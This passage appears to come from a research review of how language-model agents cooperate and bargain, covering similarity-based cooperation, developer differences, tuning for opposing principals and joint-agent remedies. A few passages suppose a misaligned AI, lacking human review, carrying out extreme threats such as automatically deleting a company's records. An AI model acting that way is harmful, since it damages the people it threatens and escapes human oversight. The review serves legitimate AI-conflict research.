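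Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, did make the second comparison, using four models that their developers have since replaced. In each of 20 rounds, two players received 10 points each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point contributed gave both players 0.8 points. If both contributed everything, each got 16 points a round, but each did better by contributing nothing. The researchers told a model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or that it was playing itself. The second statement was false in the two-player games, which paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 with Qwen3.

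The statement changed contributions by up to 4 points, but in different directions. GPT-4o, Claude and Qwen3 contributed more when told they were playing themselves if their instructions put their own payoff first, and less if their instructions put collective welfare first. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the partner's identity every round, because Claude had occasionally seemed suspicious of the repetition and in one game counted seven reminders. After these changes, GPT-4o and Claude mostly contributed less when told they were playing themselves, whatever their instructions.

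In a third version, four real copies of a model played together. Copies of Claude with instructions to favour the group contributed up to about 2.5 points more when they were told who their partners were. The same information made no significant difference for GPT-4o. Telling a model that its partner is a copy can therefore change its behaviour, but the effect can depend on details as small as how often the researchers mention it.

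### What models do when they learn how similar they are

Two agents will usually be somewhere between identical and unrelated. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, using a score from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change happening between 60% and 80%.

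A small calculation explains why a selfish agent might do this. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player that defects alone gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. Both players plan to cooperate, and one considers defecting instead. If there is a probability $b$ that a similar partner will make the same switch, the player expects

$$b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 3 = 3 - 2b,$$

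which is less than 2 if $b$ is above one half. Kundu and colleagues turn this into a general definition for symmetric games. Two players who both use strategy $s$ are in a *similarity equilibrium* if, for every alternative $s'$,

$$u(s, s) \;\ge\; u\big(s',\; b\,s' + (1-b)\,s\big),$$

where $u$ is a player's payoff from its own strategy and its partner's. With $b = 0$ the partner never follows, and the condition is the same as for a Nash equilibrium. With $b = 1$ the players are exact copies, and they have to choose the best outcome they can get by both doing the same thing.

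Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. *Causal decision theory* recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason in the second way and defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at higher scores. Two companies' agents could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same score of 95%, which is a new source of disagreement.

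The models also relied too heavily on the similarity score. In another test, the researchers said that the score came from comparing either the two models' answers to a particular set of questions or random coin tosses and dice rolls. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random sources as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude cooperated even when the score came from random sources.

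Kundu and colleagues then measured how similar the five models were and had them play each other. When the similarity score came from questions about morality or personality, the models gained about 72% of what full cooperation would have added. When it came from an exam of very hard academic questions, which the models often answered differently, they gained less than 2%. The models were the same in both cases, and only the description of their similarity changed. When the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and explanations, they nearly always considered themselves very similar.

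This kind of cooperation is easy to exploit. An agent that cooperates with anyone who appears similar gives its opponents a reason to fake the resemblance. Kundu and colleagues warn against relying on similarity scores that nobody can verify. When explaining their choices, the models hardly ever mentioned the partner's welfare. They mostly cooperated because they expected to benefit, so they would have little reason to continue once they doubted the score.

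### Models from different developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, over 51,906 trials. The models differed greatly in how often they cooperated, but much less in how well they coordinated or how much they demanded in negotiations.

| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model |
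|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate in ten social dilemmas | 1.5% | 71.5% |
| Trust in a partner (0 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Coordination rate | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Share demanded in negotiations | 0.32 | 0.51 |

Across the ten dilemmas, which include four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and games about public goods and shared resources, GPT-5 Nano cooperated least and Claude Opus 4.6 most. After a partner cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the nine most advanced models played only against fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, while the other 16 also played each other. But the gap is too large for this difference in opponents to explain.

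Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how cooperative it is. This seems to be true mainly of Anthropic, whose four larger models each cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time. OpenAI's models ranged from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's covered almost the same range, from 8.3% to 56.8%. The written reasoning of models from the same developer also tended to be similar, but this pattern disappeared when Affonso excluded Anthropic's models.

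Models can also change a lot from one generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. All three companies have released newer models since, so the exact figures may be out of date. Such large changes still matter for Hubinger's argument, because two agents from the same developer can be very different if only one of the companies using them has updated.

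The 16 models that played each other also played copies of themselves. Most cooperated at least as much with a copy as they did on average with the other models, even though they weren't told who their partner was. This fits Clifton's suggestion that similar agents get along better, but it is partly because a cooperative model's copy is also cooperative. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano will almost always defect, even though they are just as similar to each other.

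How long a conflict lasts also depends on what the two agents have in common. After a partner defected, Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated 5.1% of the time, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only 0.3% of the time, despite cooperating 56.8% of the time overall. Suppose a misunderstanding leaves two copies of the same model punishing each other, and each cooperates at its post-defection rate in every round. On average, one of the two Claude agents would cooperate again after about 10 rounds, and one of the two Gemini agents after about 167.

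Two systems can also behave similarly in most rounds and still differ in an important way. In the ninth of ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both cooperated in more than half of their games. In the last round, when a partner could no longer retaliate, Claude cooperated 56.3% of the time and Gemini never did. An agent that had seen only the first nine rounds might have expected them to act the same way in the tenth. This resembles Clifton's ultimatum example, in which two models of a Responder fit all the earlier games and differ only in their predictions for the last.

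The most capable models may be more alike. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that reasoning models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI behaved more uniformly than earlier models that don't reason before answering. All three cooperated far more with generous partners (about 91% on average) than with extortionate ones (about 18%). They still reacted differently to some cues. For example, when a partner had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more if the partner displayed cooperative emotions. The study covers only one model from each company, and Affonso found a wide spread even among advanced models, from 23% for GPT-5.3 to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

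### Whether models notice the same things

Similar agents may also find it easier to settle on the same focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model had to choose the same answer as "another LLM". The researchers then calculated how often two randomly chosen players would match. If $m_j$ of the $n$ players choose answer $j$, this probability is

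$$\sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

A mixed group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched more often than models from different families, which is direct evidence that similarity helps agents find a focal point. But people still did better than models from the same family on the Nottingham questions.

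Many models missed the answers that people converged on. One question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People mostly chose 2000 when they had to guess what someone else would say, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. On another question, two people would give the same answer about 87% of the time, usually "win money". Two models would match only about 54% of the time, because many of them chose "win chocolate".

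More reasoning didn't help the models match. When GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, reasoned for longer, it often gave an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options, so its partner's first option could be different. An instruction to imagine being from Nottingham and playing with someone else from Nottingham was more effective. On a question about choosing a time of the week, it raised the models' chance of matching to about 95%, and nearly all of them chose Saturday night. Developers may therefore be able to create a shared focal point with a sentence or two, even for models they trained separately.

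### When identical agents want different things

These experiments are good evidence that similarity helps agents match each other's choices, but much weaker evidence that it helps them bargain. The games had known payoffs and nothing of real value at stake. No agent had private information about its payoffs or a way to commit to a threat, so the results have little bearing on whether similar priors would prevent conflicts in which private information matters.

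Even with no secrets, similarity solves only part of a bargaining problem. Suppose two copies of a model play the battery game, and each names its own company's favourite price with the same probability $p$. The prices match when exactly one agent names its favourite, so each company earns on average

$$30\,p(1-p) + 10\,p(1-p) = 40\,p(1-p).$$

Each company's expected payoff is highest when $p$ is one half, at $10. That is better than the $7.50 each earns in the random equilibrium, but only half the $20 each would get from a shared coin.

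To do better without a coin, the copies have to treat the buyer and the seller differently, for example by always using the seller's price. Two copies are more likely than two strangers to think of the same rule. But each works for a company that would gain from a different rule, and being alike gives neither a reason to be the one that yields.

Affonso's figures for negotiation illustrate the same problem. In one game, two players each demand a share of 100 points and get nothing if their demands total more than 100. The average demands in his study ranged from 32% to 51%. An agent that always demands 51% will reach a deal with one that demands 32%, leaving 17 points unclaimed, but two copies of the more demanding agent will get nothing. This game also has an easy solution, since an even split is both fair and obvious. Clifton's lopsided game of Chicken has no such solution, because taking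 turns and equalising the payoffs both look fair. None of these studies tested whether two copies would choose the same solution when their principals preferred different ones.

Aharon and colleagues come closest to testing a conflict of interest with the Bargaining Table, a game in which two players see disks of different values on a board and each independently assigns every disk to one player or the other. If they agree on a disk, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. The researchers paired GPT-oss-120B's choices with those of students who had played the game earlier, and the two sides together earned about 61 points, compared with about 51 for two students. The model never played against another model, so the experiment doesn't show how two copies would do.

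The researchers calculated that two players who both greedily assign every disk to themselves disagree about all of them and together lose about 42 points. A cooperative strategy, which earned a combined 66 to 76 points when paired with a student, assigns each disk to whichever player is closer. Two players who both follow this rule always agree, even though it gives them different disks.

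## How tuning agents for different principals can undo the similarity

Two companies that rent the same model may later train their agents separately. Clifton raised this possibility in the discussion of Hubinger's post, *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*. He thought that as developers modify their systems or use them to produce successors, they may tune each one separately to represent its principal in bargaining. This may introduce important differences in priors and notions of fairness between systems that were nearly identical at first. He said he had little intuition about how large these differences would be compared with those between systems that had been less alike from the start.

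Hubinger replied that, with such tuning, people with AI assistants would be bargaining with each other rather than with a misaligned AI. He expected this to work out much better, because people are less likely than a misaligned AI to carry out crazy threats. He did not dispute that the agents may diverge, only how much harm would follow.

### How far tuning can push two copies apart

The problem that Clifton describes arises when tuning agents for different goals also changes what each agent considers fair or what it expects from the other. The battery company wants a high price and the carmaker wants a low one, whatever agents they use. Despite these different goals, the agents can still make a deal if both consider $80 fair and expect the other to accept it.

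A simple model helps with Clifton's comparison. Suppose the seller's agent comes from a model that considers $f_S$ a fair price, and the buyer's agent comes from a model that considers $f_B$ fair. Tuning raises the seller's figure by $t_S$ and lowers the buyer's by $t_B$. If the two agents will concede at most $k$ between them, the sale fails when

$$(f_S - f_B) + (t_S + t_B) > k.$$

Using the same model for both agents removes the difference between the models' fair prices, but not the gap that tuning adds. Suppose tuning raises the seller's price by $5 and lowers the buyer's by $5, and the two agents will concede at most $12 between them. Two copies of one model end up $10 apart and make a deal. If the agents come from different models whose fair prices differ by $15, in either direction with equal probability, they end up $25 apart half the time and fail to agree. The rest of the time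 the buyer's figure is higher than the seller's, so they agree easily. In this example, sharing a model raises the chance of a deal from 50% to 100%.

Now suppose tuning moves each agent by $7. The copies are always $14 apart and always fail to agree, while agents from different models still fail only half the time. Differences between developers' models are partly accidental and sometimes make agreement easier, but each company has a reason to tune its agent in its own favour, which pushes the agents apart. Strong tuning could therefore leave two copies of the same model worse off than two agents from different models.

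### Four routes to divergence

| Route | Goals | Priors | Ideas of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the principal's payoff alone | Changes them | Changes them, through the opponents in training | May change them as a side effect |
| Instructions and personas | Change them | Usually change them less | Change them if the instructions describe what is fair |
| Private data about counterparts | No direct effect | Changes them if the agent trains on the data | May change them if the data show customary prices |
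| Successors of diverged models | Can inherit the differences | Can inherit the differences | Can inherit the differences |

In the first route, a developer rewards an agent only for what it wins for its own side. The agent also learns what to expect from the counterparts it meets in training. The two agents in the original battery case could have started as copies of the same model and still learned in training to hold out for different prices.

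Instructions do not change an agent's weights, so a company can withdraw its instructions, or two companies can agree to use the same ones. Training is harder to reverse and harder for a counterpart to inspect.

Private data can change an agent's beliefs without changing its goals. Suppose the seller's agent has records of 500 carmakers and the buyer's agent has records of 500 battery makers. If the agents consult these records during the talks, they have different private information, and each can allow for information the other might have. If the companies instead train their agents on the records, each agent brings the resulting expectations to every later negotiation. Those expectations work like a prior, and the agents may be unable to identify their source.

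Small differences can add up over successive generations of agents. Suppose each generation of tuning moves each agent's fair price by $2 in its own company's favour, widening the gap between two agents by $4. If the two will concede at most $12 in total, they can still agree after three generations, but not after four.

### Training for the principal's payoff

In the 2017 experiment by Lewis and colleagues, agents negotiated in words over bundles of items. As described earlier, the reward-trained agent failed more often with people, which suggested that training for payoff could affect more than an agent's goal. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, reads the experiment as clear evidence that such training destroys the symmetry between the two sides' results. But Singh also cites later work by Chawla and colleagues in which selfish reinforcement learning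 did not always make outcomes less fair.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) studied modern language models in much more detail. A buyer and a seller haggled over a product for up to ten rounds, and neither knew the other's limit. The researchers first ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations, in which five models played every combination of buyer and seller over the same 600 listings, 400 of which allowed a worthwhile deal.

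The tournament suggests that hard bargaining doesn't always lead to fewer deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models. It then conceded faster than the others and closed 95.6% of the worthwhile deals, the highest rate of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest of the buyers but closed only 86.4%, the lowest rate in either role. All five models are now out of date, but an agent that demands a lot and gives way at the right time can evidently reach agreement often.

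Bergemann and colleagues then trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model. In the first stage, it imitated negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, it learned by reinforcement while bargaining against GPT-4.1. The researchers tested it against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which it had not met in training. The larger version changed most as a seller:

| Stage | Deals with GPT-4.1 | Seller's share of the gains | Deals with o3-mini | Seller's share of the gains |
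|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 97.3% | 39.4% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| After imitation | 49.3% | 51–68% | 41.0% | 51–68% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 40.2% | 95.5% | 37.8% |

The shares count only completed deals, and the ranges for the imitation stage cover both model sizes and all price levels. When failed talks are included, the seller's share of the available gains fell from about 38% before training to at most 34% after imitation, and GPT-4.1's share fell from about 59% to at most 24%. The seller had learned through imitation to hold out for good terms, and both sides did worse on average.

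Bergemann and colleagues attribute the change to selectivity, but a mismatch between partners may also have contributed. Qwen3 was trained on negotiations in which both sides bargained like DeepSeek-R1, so its bargaining style may have relied on concessions that GPT-4.1 and o3-mini did not make. The researchers did not pair it with DeepSeek-R1 or another trained copy, which could have separated the two explanations. The experiment also shows how a later model can inherit a bargaining style from an earlier one, even one from another developer.

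Reinforcement learning brought the deals back because the researchers rewarded Qwen3 with its share of the gains from a deal and gave it no outcome reward for walking away. Selling below its own cost also earned no reward, so the training did not directly discourage bad deals. A higher agreement rate is an improvement only if the agreements benefit both sides, and some of these did not. When no worthwhile deal existed, the smaller Qwen3 accepted a deal anyway in 6.5% of its talks as a seller with o3-mini after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.25% after the imitation stage.

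Training for payoff can also help an agent deal with a stubborn counterpart. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller with an unyielding persona. A 30-billion-parameter buyer trained on its economic results reached a deal in 40.04% of cases, compared with 6.64% for GPT-5.4. The trained buyer also earned more on average, so it wasn't reaching deals just by giving in. But only the buyer had to learn to work around the other side's stubbornness.

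The penalty for failure can matter as much as the goal. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a training reward that falls below zero if talks end without a deal. To see what such a penalty does, suppose a seller asks for a share $x$ of the gains and the buyer accepts with probability $1 - x$. With a penalty of $\lambda$, the seller's average reward is

$$x(1-x) - \lambda x,$$

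which is highest at $x = (1-\lambda)/2$. Without a penalty, the seller asks for half and half of the talks succeed. With a penalty of 0.5, it asks for a quarter and three-quarters of the talks succeed. However, its company then earns about 19% of the gains on average instead of 25%. A company that cares only about its own profit would leave the penalty out.

*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) instead gave agents with different personas a shared aim. It trained them to settle value conflicts through discussion and gave them no reward when they failed to agree. Agreement rose from about 92% to about 97%, mostly within the first 500 of 1,900 training steps, though it remained harder for some of the 25 pairs of personas than for others. Training can therefore make agents with different roles more likely to agree, but companies with opposing interests may not choose this kind of training.

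### Changing the goal can also change the beliefs

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tuned GPT-4o towards two different sets of preferences. One version was self-interested. The other was partly Kantian, which means it also asked what it would get if everyone acted as it did. The agent's utility was

$$u = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, \hat{y}) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x).$$

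Here $\pi$ is the agent's own expected payoff, $x$ is its strategy, and $\hat{y}$ is what it believes the other player will do. The weight $\kappa$ was 0 for the self-interested version and 0.5 for the Kantian one.

Each version trained on 400 examples of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. The examples worked out the best strategy for the chosen preferences, and all 800 assumed the same beliefs about other players. Lu and colleagues then asked both versions how often they expected others to cooperate:

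| Situation | Assumed in training | GPT-4o before tuning | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other player moves first | 33% | 53% | 50% | 85% |
| After seeing cooperation | 28% | 67% | 50% | 80% |
| After seeing defection | 11% | 33% | 46% | 17% |

Neither version adopted the beliefs in its training examples, and their answers differed widely. Changing a model's goals also changed its stated beliefs about others, even though the researchers had tried to hold those beliefs fixed. This is the most direct evidence for the part of Clifton's conjecture that concerns priors. Describing the two characters in the model's instructions, without any training, changed its stated beliefs modestly.

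A model may not act on the beliefs it states, though. In one version of the game, each player got 45 if both cooperated and 15 if both defected, while a lone defector got 90 and its partner 10. The self-interested version of the model cooperated every time, even though its stated beliefs implied that it would earn 27.5 on average by cooperating first and about 50 by defecting first. Lu and colleagues suspect that this came from their choice of training examples, many of which recommended cooperating first.

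Tuning also changed how the models responded to unequal offers, although neither had trained on any. In an ultimatum game, the two players split 100 points, and each got 10 if the responder refused. The table shows how often responders accepted, with results from people in an earlier experiment for comparison.

| Offer to the responder | People | GPT-4o before tuning | Self-interested version | Kantian version |
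|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Under both sets of preferences, accepting 15 is better than getting 10, but the versions behaved as if they had acquired different, stricter standards for offers. The Kantian version was more likely than the self-interested one to refuse an offer of 40, but less likely to refuse an offer of 25. They would still have agreed with each other in this game, because both always proposed an equal split when they moved first. They might not have agreed in a negotiation without such an easy solution.

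The ordinary training that turns a raw language model into an assistant can change how it predicts other players will act. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of models from before and after this training. Each model predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, including bargaining and price negotiation. The raw model predicted people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-shot games, the assistant model did better, by about four comparisons to one.

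Shapira and colleagues explain that the training makes models predict behaviour that people approve of, which is a poor guide once players begin to retaliate or build a reputation. Telling the models to take a selfish or a fair point of view did not remove the raw models' advantage. If every developer trains its assistants this way, the assistants may all make the same mistake and still have similar priors. But a company that trains its negotiator to predict real customers could remove this bias from it, and the negotiator's expectations about behaviour would then differ from those of agents that still have the bias.

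In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what the other side valued. These agents modelled the preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better results. The opening offers influenced the final terms much more. For these agents, tuning that changes their opening offers might therefore matter more than private data about the counterpart.

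### What aggressive instructions do to identical models

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3 12B bargain, one representing automated cars and the other human-driven cars, much as in *Sharing the Road*. In each of up to five rounds, both agents claimed a share of the road, and they had a deal if their claims added up to no more than 100%. The researchers told each agent either to seek a fair division or to get as much as possible for its own side.

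Of the 1,080 trials, 750 (69.4%) ended in agreement. The overall figure hides large differences:

| Automated cars' agent | Human-driven cars' agent | Agreements in 270 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | 269 | 99.6% |
| Fair | Aggressive | 229 | 84.8% |
| Aggressive | Fair | 169 | 62.6% |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 83 | 30.7% |

The fair agents also represented different groups, so having different principals did not prevent agreement. The two aggressive agents had the same weights and almost the same instructions but usually failed to agree, which suggests that similar agents can bargain badly when they share a habit of demanding more.

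If the agents didn't agree, the rules divided the road in proportion to the number of cars on each side, but the delay reduced the value of each share by about 34%. Both agents knew this and could have avoided the loss simply by claiming those exact shares in the first round, so every breakdown was a bargaining failure. In one example, the two claims added up to 105% at first and 142% by the last round.

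The mixed pairs are harder to interpret because the two aggressive agents' instructions differed slightly. Agreement was more common when the fair agent represented the automated cars. But the aggressive agent for the automated cars could seek more road "even if this harms" human drivers, while the instructions for the human drivers' aggressive agent mentioned only reducing the automated cars' share. The harsher wording may explain part of the difference in agreement.

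Giving both agents the same facts did not always help either. In half of the trials, both agents received general information about traffic, including that human drivers need longer gaps and that more automated cars can fit into the same space. When only the agent for the human-driven cars was fair, this information lowered the agreement rate from 70.4% to 54.8%. The information may have given each side another argument for a larger share. The effect was much smaller in the other pairings.

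The experiment shows that instructions alone can cause frequent failures between copies. It provides less evidence about fairness rules or priors, because the aggressive agents had instructions to pursue their own side's interest and bargain forcefully. A company can also withdraw such instructions much more easily than it can reverse a change to the weights.

### Are people with AI assistants safer bargainers?

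Hubinger's reply is most convincing when people keep control of the most dangerous decisions. In the ransom example, the attacker's agent might propose software that automatically deletes the company's records. A human principal who reviews the plan might refuse, perhaps because a failed threat would bring in the police, but a misaligned AI with no human principal would not face that review.

But the reply depends on the assistant inheriting its principal's restraint, and tuning an agent to serve a person's interests does not guarantee that. In Lu and colleagues' ultimatum game, people accepted an offer of 15 points 81% of the time, but the self-interested version of GPT-4o never did. Someone who delegated to that version would have lost deals that most people would have taken.

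People may also give their agents instructions that make conflict more likely. An instruction to put their own side first was enough to make Zhou and colleagues' aggressive agents fail in 69% of their trials, without anyone having to build a misaligned AI. A company could give the same instruction without expecting its counterpart to do so too.

Human control also offers less protection once an agent has made a binding commitment. The ransom software, for example, deletes the records even if the attacker has second thoughts. People have also fought many wars without AI. Hubinger may be right that people carry out fewer extreme threats than a misaligned AI would, but this does not make bargaining between people's agents safe.

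Another commenter on Hubinger's post asked whether fine-tuning could make an aligned system misaligned. If it could, separate tuning might bring back the situation Hubinger considered worse. His reply therefore gives reason to think the worst outcomes are less likely under certain conditions, but it does not answer Clifton's question about how much the agents would differ after tuning.

### The experiment that is missing

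No one seems to have published an experiment that tunes copies of one model for opposing sides of a negotiation and then measures how often they agree. Bergemann and colleagues tested their trained models only against other companies' models. Zhou and colleagues put copies of one model on opposing sides but changed only their instructions. Stastny and colleagues trained agents with different welfare functions, but those agents did not start as copies of a capable model.

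Lu and colleagues came closest, by having their self-interested and Kantian versions of GPT-4o compete as two firms. The firms set prices over 300 rounds, in three runs under each of two sets of instructions. The competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximised their joint profit was 1.93. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, the firms' prices settled between these two levels. When the instructions encouraged undercutting, prices stayed closer to the competitive level. The Kantian version tended to pick a price and stay near it, while the self-interested version adjusted more. But the firms could make sales without agreeing on anything, so the experiment could not measure failed negotiations.

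A direct test would start with several copies of one model. Separate teams would tune some copies to represent buyers and others to represent sellers, without sharing their data or methods. For comparison, other teams would do the same with models from different developers. The researchers would then measure the average share of the possible gains that each kind of pair loses, both before and after tuning. Let $L$ be this loss. The fraction of the shared model's advantage that survives is

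$$\frac{L_{\text{different, tuned}} - L_{\text{same, tuned}}}{L_{\text{different, untuned}} - L_{\text{same, untuned}}}.$$

Suppose that before tuning, agents from different models lose 20% of the gains and copies of the same model lose 5%. After tuning, they lose 35% and 29%. The copies' advantage has shrunk from 15 points to 6, so 40% of it remains. A figure near zero would mean that tuning had undone the benefit of starting alike, and a negative figure would mean that copies now lost more than agents from different models. Measuring this percentage would provide the comparison that Clifton left open.

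The test would also have to separate different goals from different priors and fairness rules. One way is to train some buyers and sellers together, with the same opposing goals as the separately trained agents. If the pairs trained together usually agree and the others don't, opposing goals cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers could then look for the cause in what separate training had changed:

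- To measure ideas of fairness, they could ask each agent to settle a dispute between two strangers, before and after tuning. An agent with no stake in the outcome has less reason to disguise a demand as a principle.
- To measure priors, they could ask how likely a counterpart is to bluff or give way, and compare the answers with the agent's actual offers. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that the two may not match.
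- To find out whether a difference in priors causes failures, they could tell each agent what the other expects and see whether more talks succeed.

Even heavily tuned copies may agree if they can split everything equally, so Clifton's lopsided game of Chicken would be a harder test. A second game with a threat and private information could test the effect of priors.

The experiment would need more than one training run for each role, because it also has to measure how much separate runs differ. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* uses a single run for each combination of model size and learning rate. Even if runs did not differ, the experiment would need about 430 negotiations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the agreement rate from 95% to 90%.

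The researchers would also have to count losses from delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language models bargaining over supply contracts reached agreement in 98% to 99% of cases, but they took about three rounds when ideal bargainers would have needed one or two. With these losses included, the agents kept only about 66% of the possible gains.

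## Ways to restore agreement or limit the cost of failure

Proposed remedies differ in how much the principals have to agree on before their agents meet. Two companies could agree to build a single agent that serves them both, or one company could change its own agent without asking anyone, for example by making it norm-adaptive or having it sometimes refuse unfair offers. Remedies that need less agreement are easier to adopt, but some talks will often still fail under them, and the aim is to make those failures less harmful.

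### One agent for both sides

If the battery company and the carmaker shared an agent, neither would have to guess what the other's agent would do. They would still have to decide what the shared agent should aim for, and they might differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies this case.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They disagree about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors. Alice is 90% sure that it will have a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will have a green one. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 90% of 30, or 27. Both prefer the second policy, although one of them will end up with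 nothing.

Critch proves that every Pareto-efficient policy for a shared machine follows this pattern. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights that the owners' interests start with, and let $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ be the probabilities that the owners assigned to everything the machine has observed so far. The machine then chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1 P_1(o)\,E_1[U_1 \mid o, a] \;+\; w_2 P_2(o)\,E_2[U_2 \mid o, a].$$

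Here $E_1[U_1 \mid o, a]$ is the payoff owner 1 expects from the action, according to owner 1's own beliefs. The weights shift towards whichever owner predicted the observations better. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of one half each. After the robot sees red, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores 10. Critch shows that if the weights never changed, at least one owner would expect less than 27.

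This answer to the prior selection problem is unusual because the owners don't have to agree on a prior. They keep their own beliefs and in effect bet on them, but the stakes can grow very large. If Alice assigned 60% probability to each of the machine's observations and Bob assigned 50%, their equal starting weights would become about 86% and 14% after ten observations, and 99.6% and 0.4% after thirty. Bob accepted the arrangement because he expected to be the better predictor. He will want to leave once he starts losing, so the joint agent works only if he can't.

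The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. A machine that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-efficient, so the owners must still bargain over the weights, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Critch also assumes that each owner knows the other's beliefs and has already used them to revise their own. If only Bob has seen the robot's sensor readings, Alice should ask what he knows before betting against him.

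In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges of the Center on Long-Term Risk tentatively prefers that developers build one joint AI system rather than several compatible ones. A joint system removes the need for bargaining between AIs, and developers would find it harder to back out of than an agreement on standards. But he doubts that most developers would choose it, because rival teams would have to agree on how to govern the project and work together. He knew of no case in which competitors had merged just to solve a coordination problem. The European countries that founded the physics laboratory CERN, for example, joined forces because none of them could afford its facilities alone. A single powerful agent would also be a single point of failure and would give great power to whoever controlled it.

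### Separate agents with compatible rules

Developers can also keep their agents separate and agree on how those agents will bargain. They probably can't agree on priors and fairness rules directly, because a neural network may represent these only implicitly. Torges suggests that they agree on features of the training instead. They could adopt the same welfare function and a policy for identifying and punishing departures from it. They could also give the same instructions to the people who rate their agents' behaviour in bargaining exercises, or write common guidelines for high-stakes negotiations. Such an agreement could require a common procedure only when failure would be catastrophic, and let the agents bargain as they like otherwise.

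Two AIs with different ideas of fairness might not be able to settle the difference themselves. They would need a procedure for doing so, and any procedure is likely to favour one of them. They would then have to bargain over the procedure, which is the same kind of problem. Torges argues that developers are in a better position to resolve such differences because they know less about who would benefit from each arrangement.

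Suppose one possible rule would give company A 60 and company B 40, and another would do the reverse. If neither company can tell which rule favours it, each expects 50 from either rule, and a single message is enough to settle on one. If each is 90% sure which rule favours it, it expects 58 from that rule and 42 from the other, so the two companies have a reason to push for different rules. The best time to agree is early, before the companies learn much about their future bargaining positions, but they may not yet see why they need an agreement.

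Studies of people suggest how much separate upbringing can matter. Torges cites ultimatum game experiments in which the average offer by Western students was usually between 42% and 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Most studies that paired people from different cultures found that they cooperated less than people from the same culture. He considers this last finding weak evidence because distrust of strangers could also explain it.

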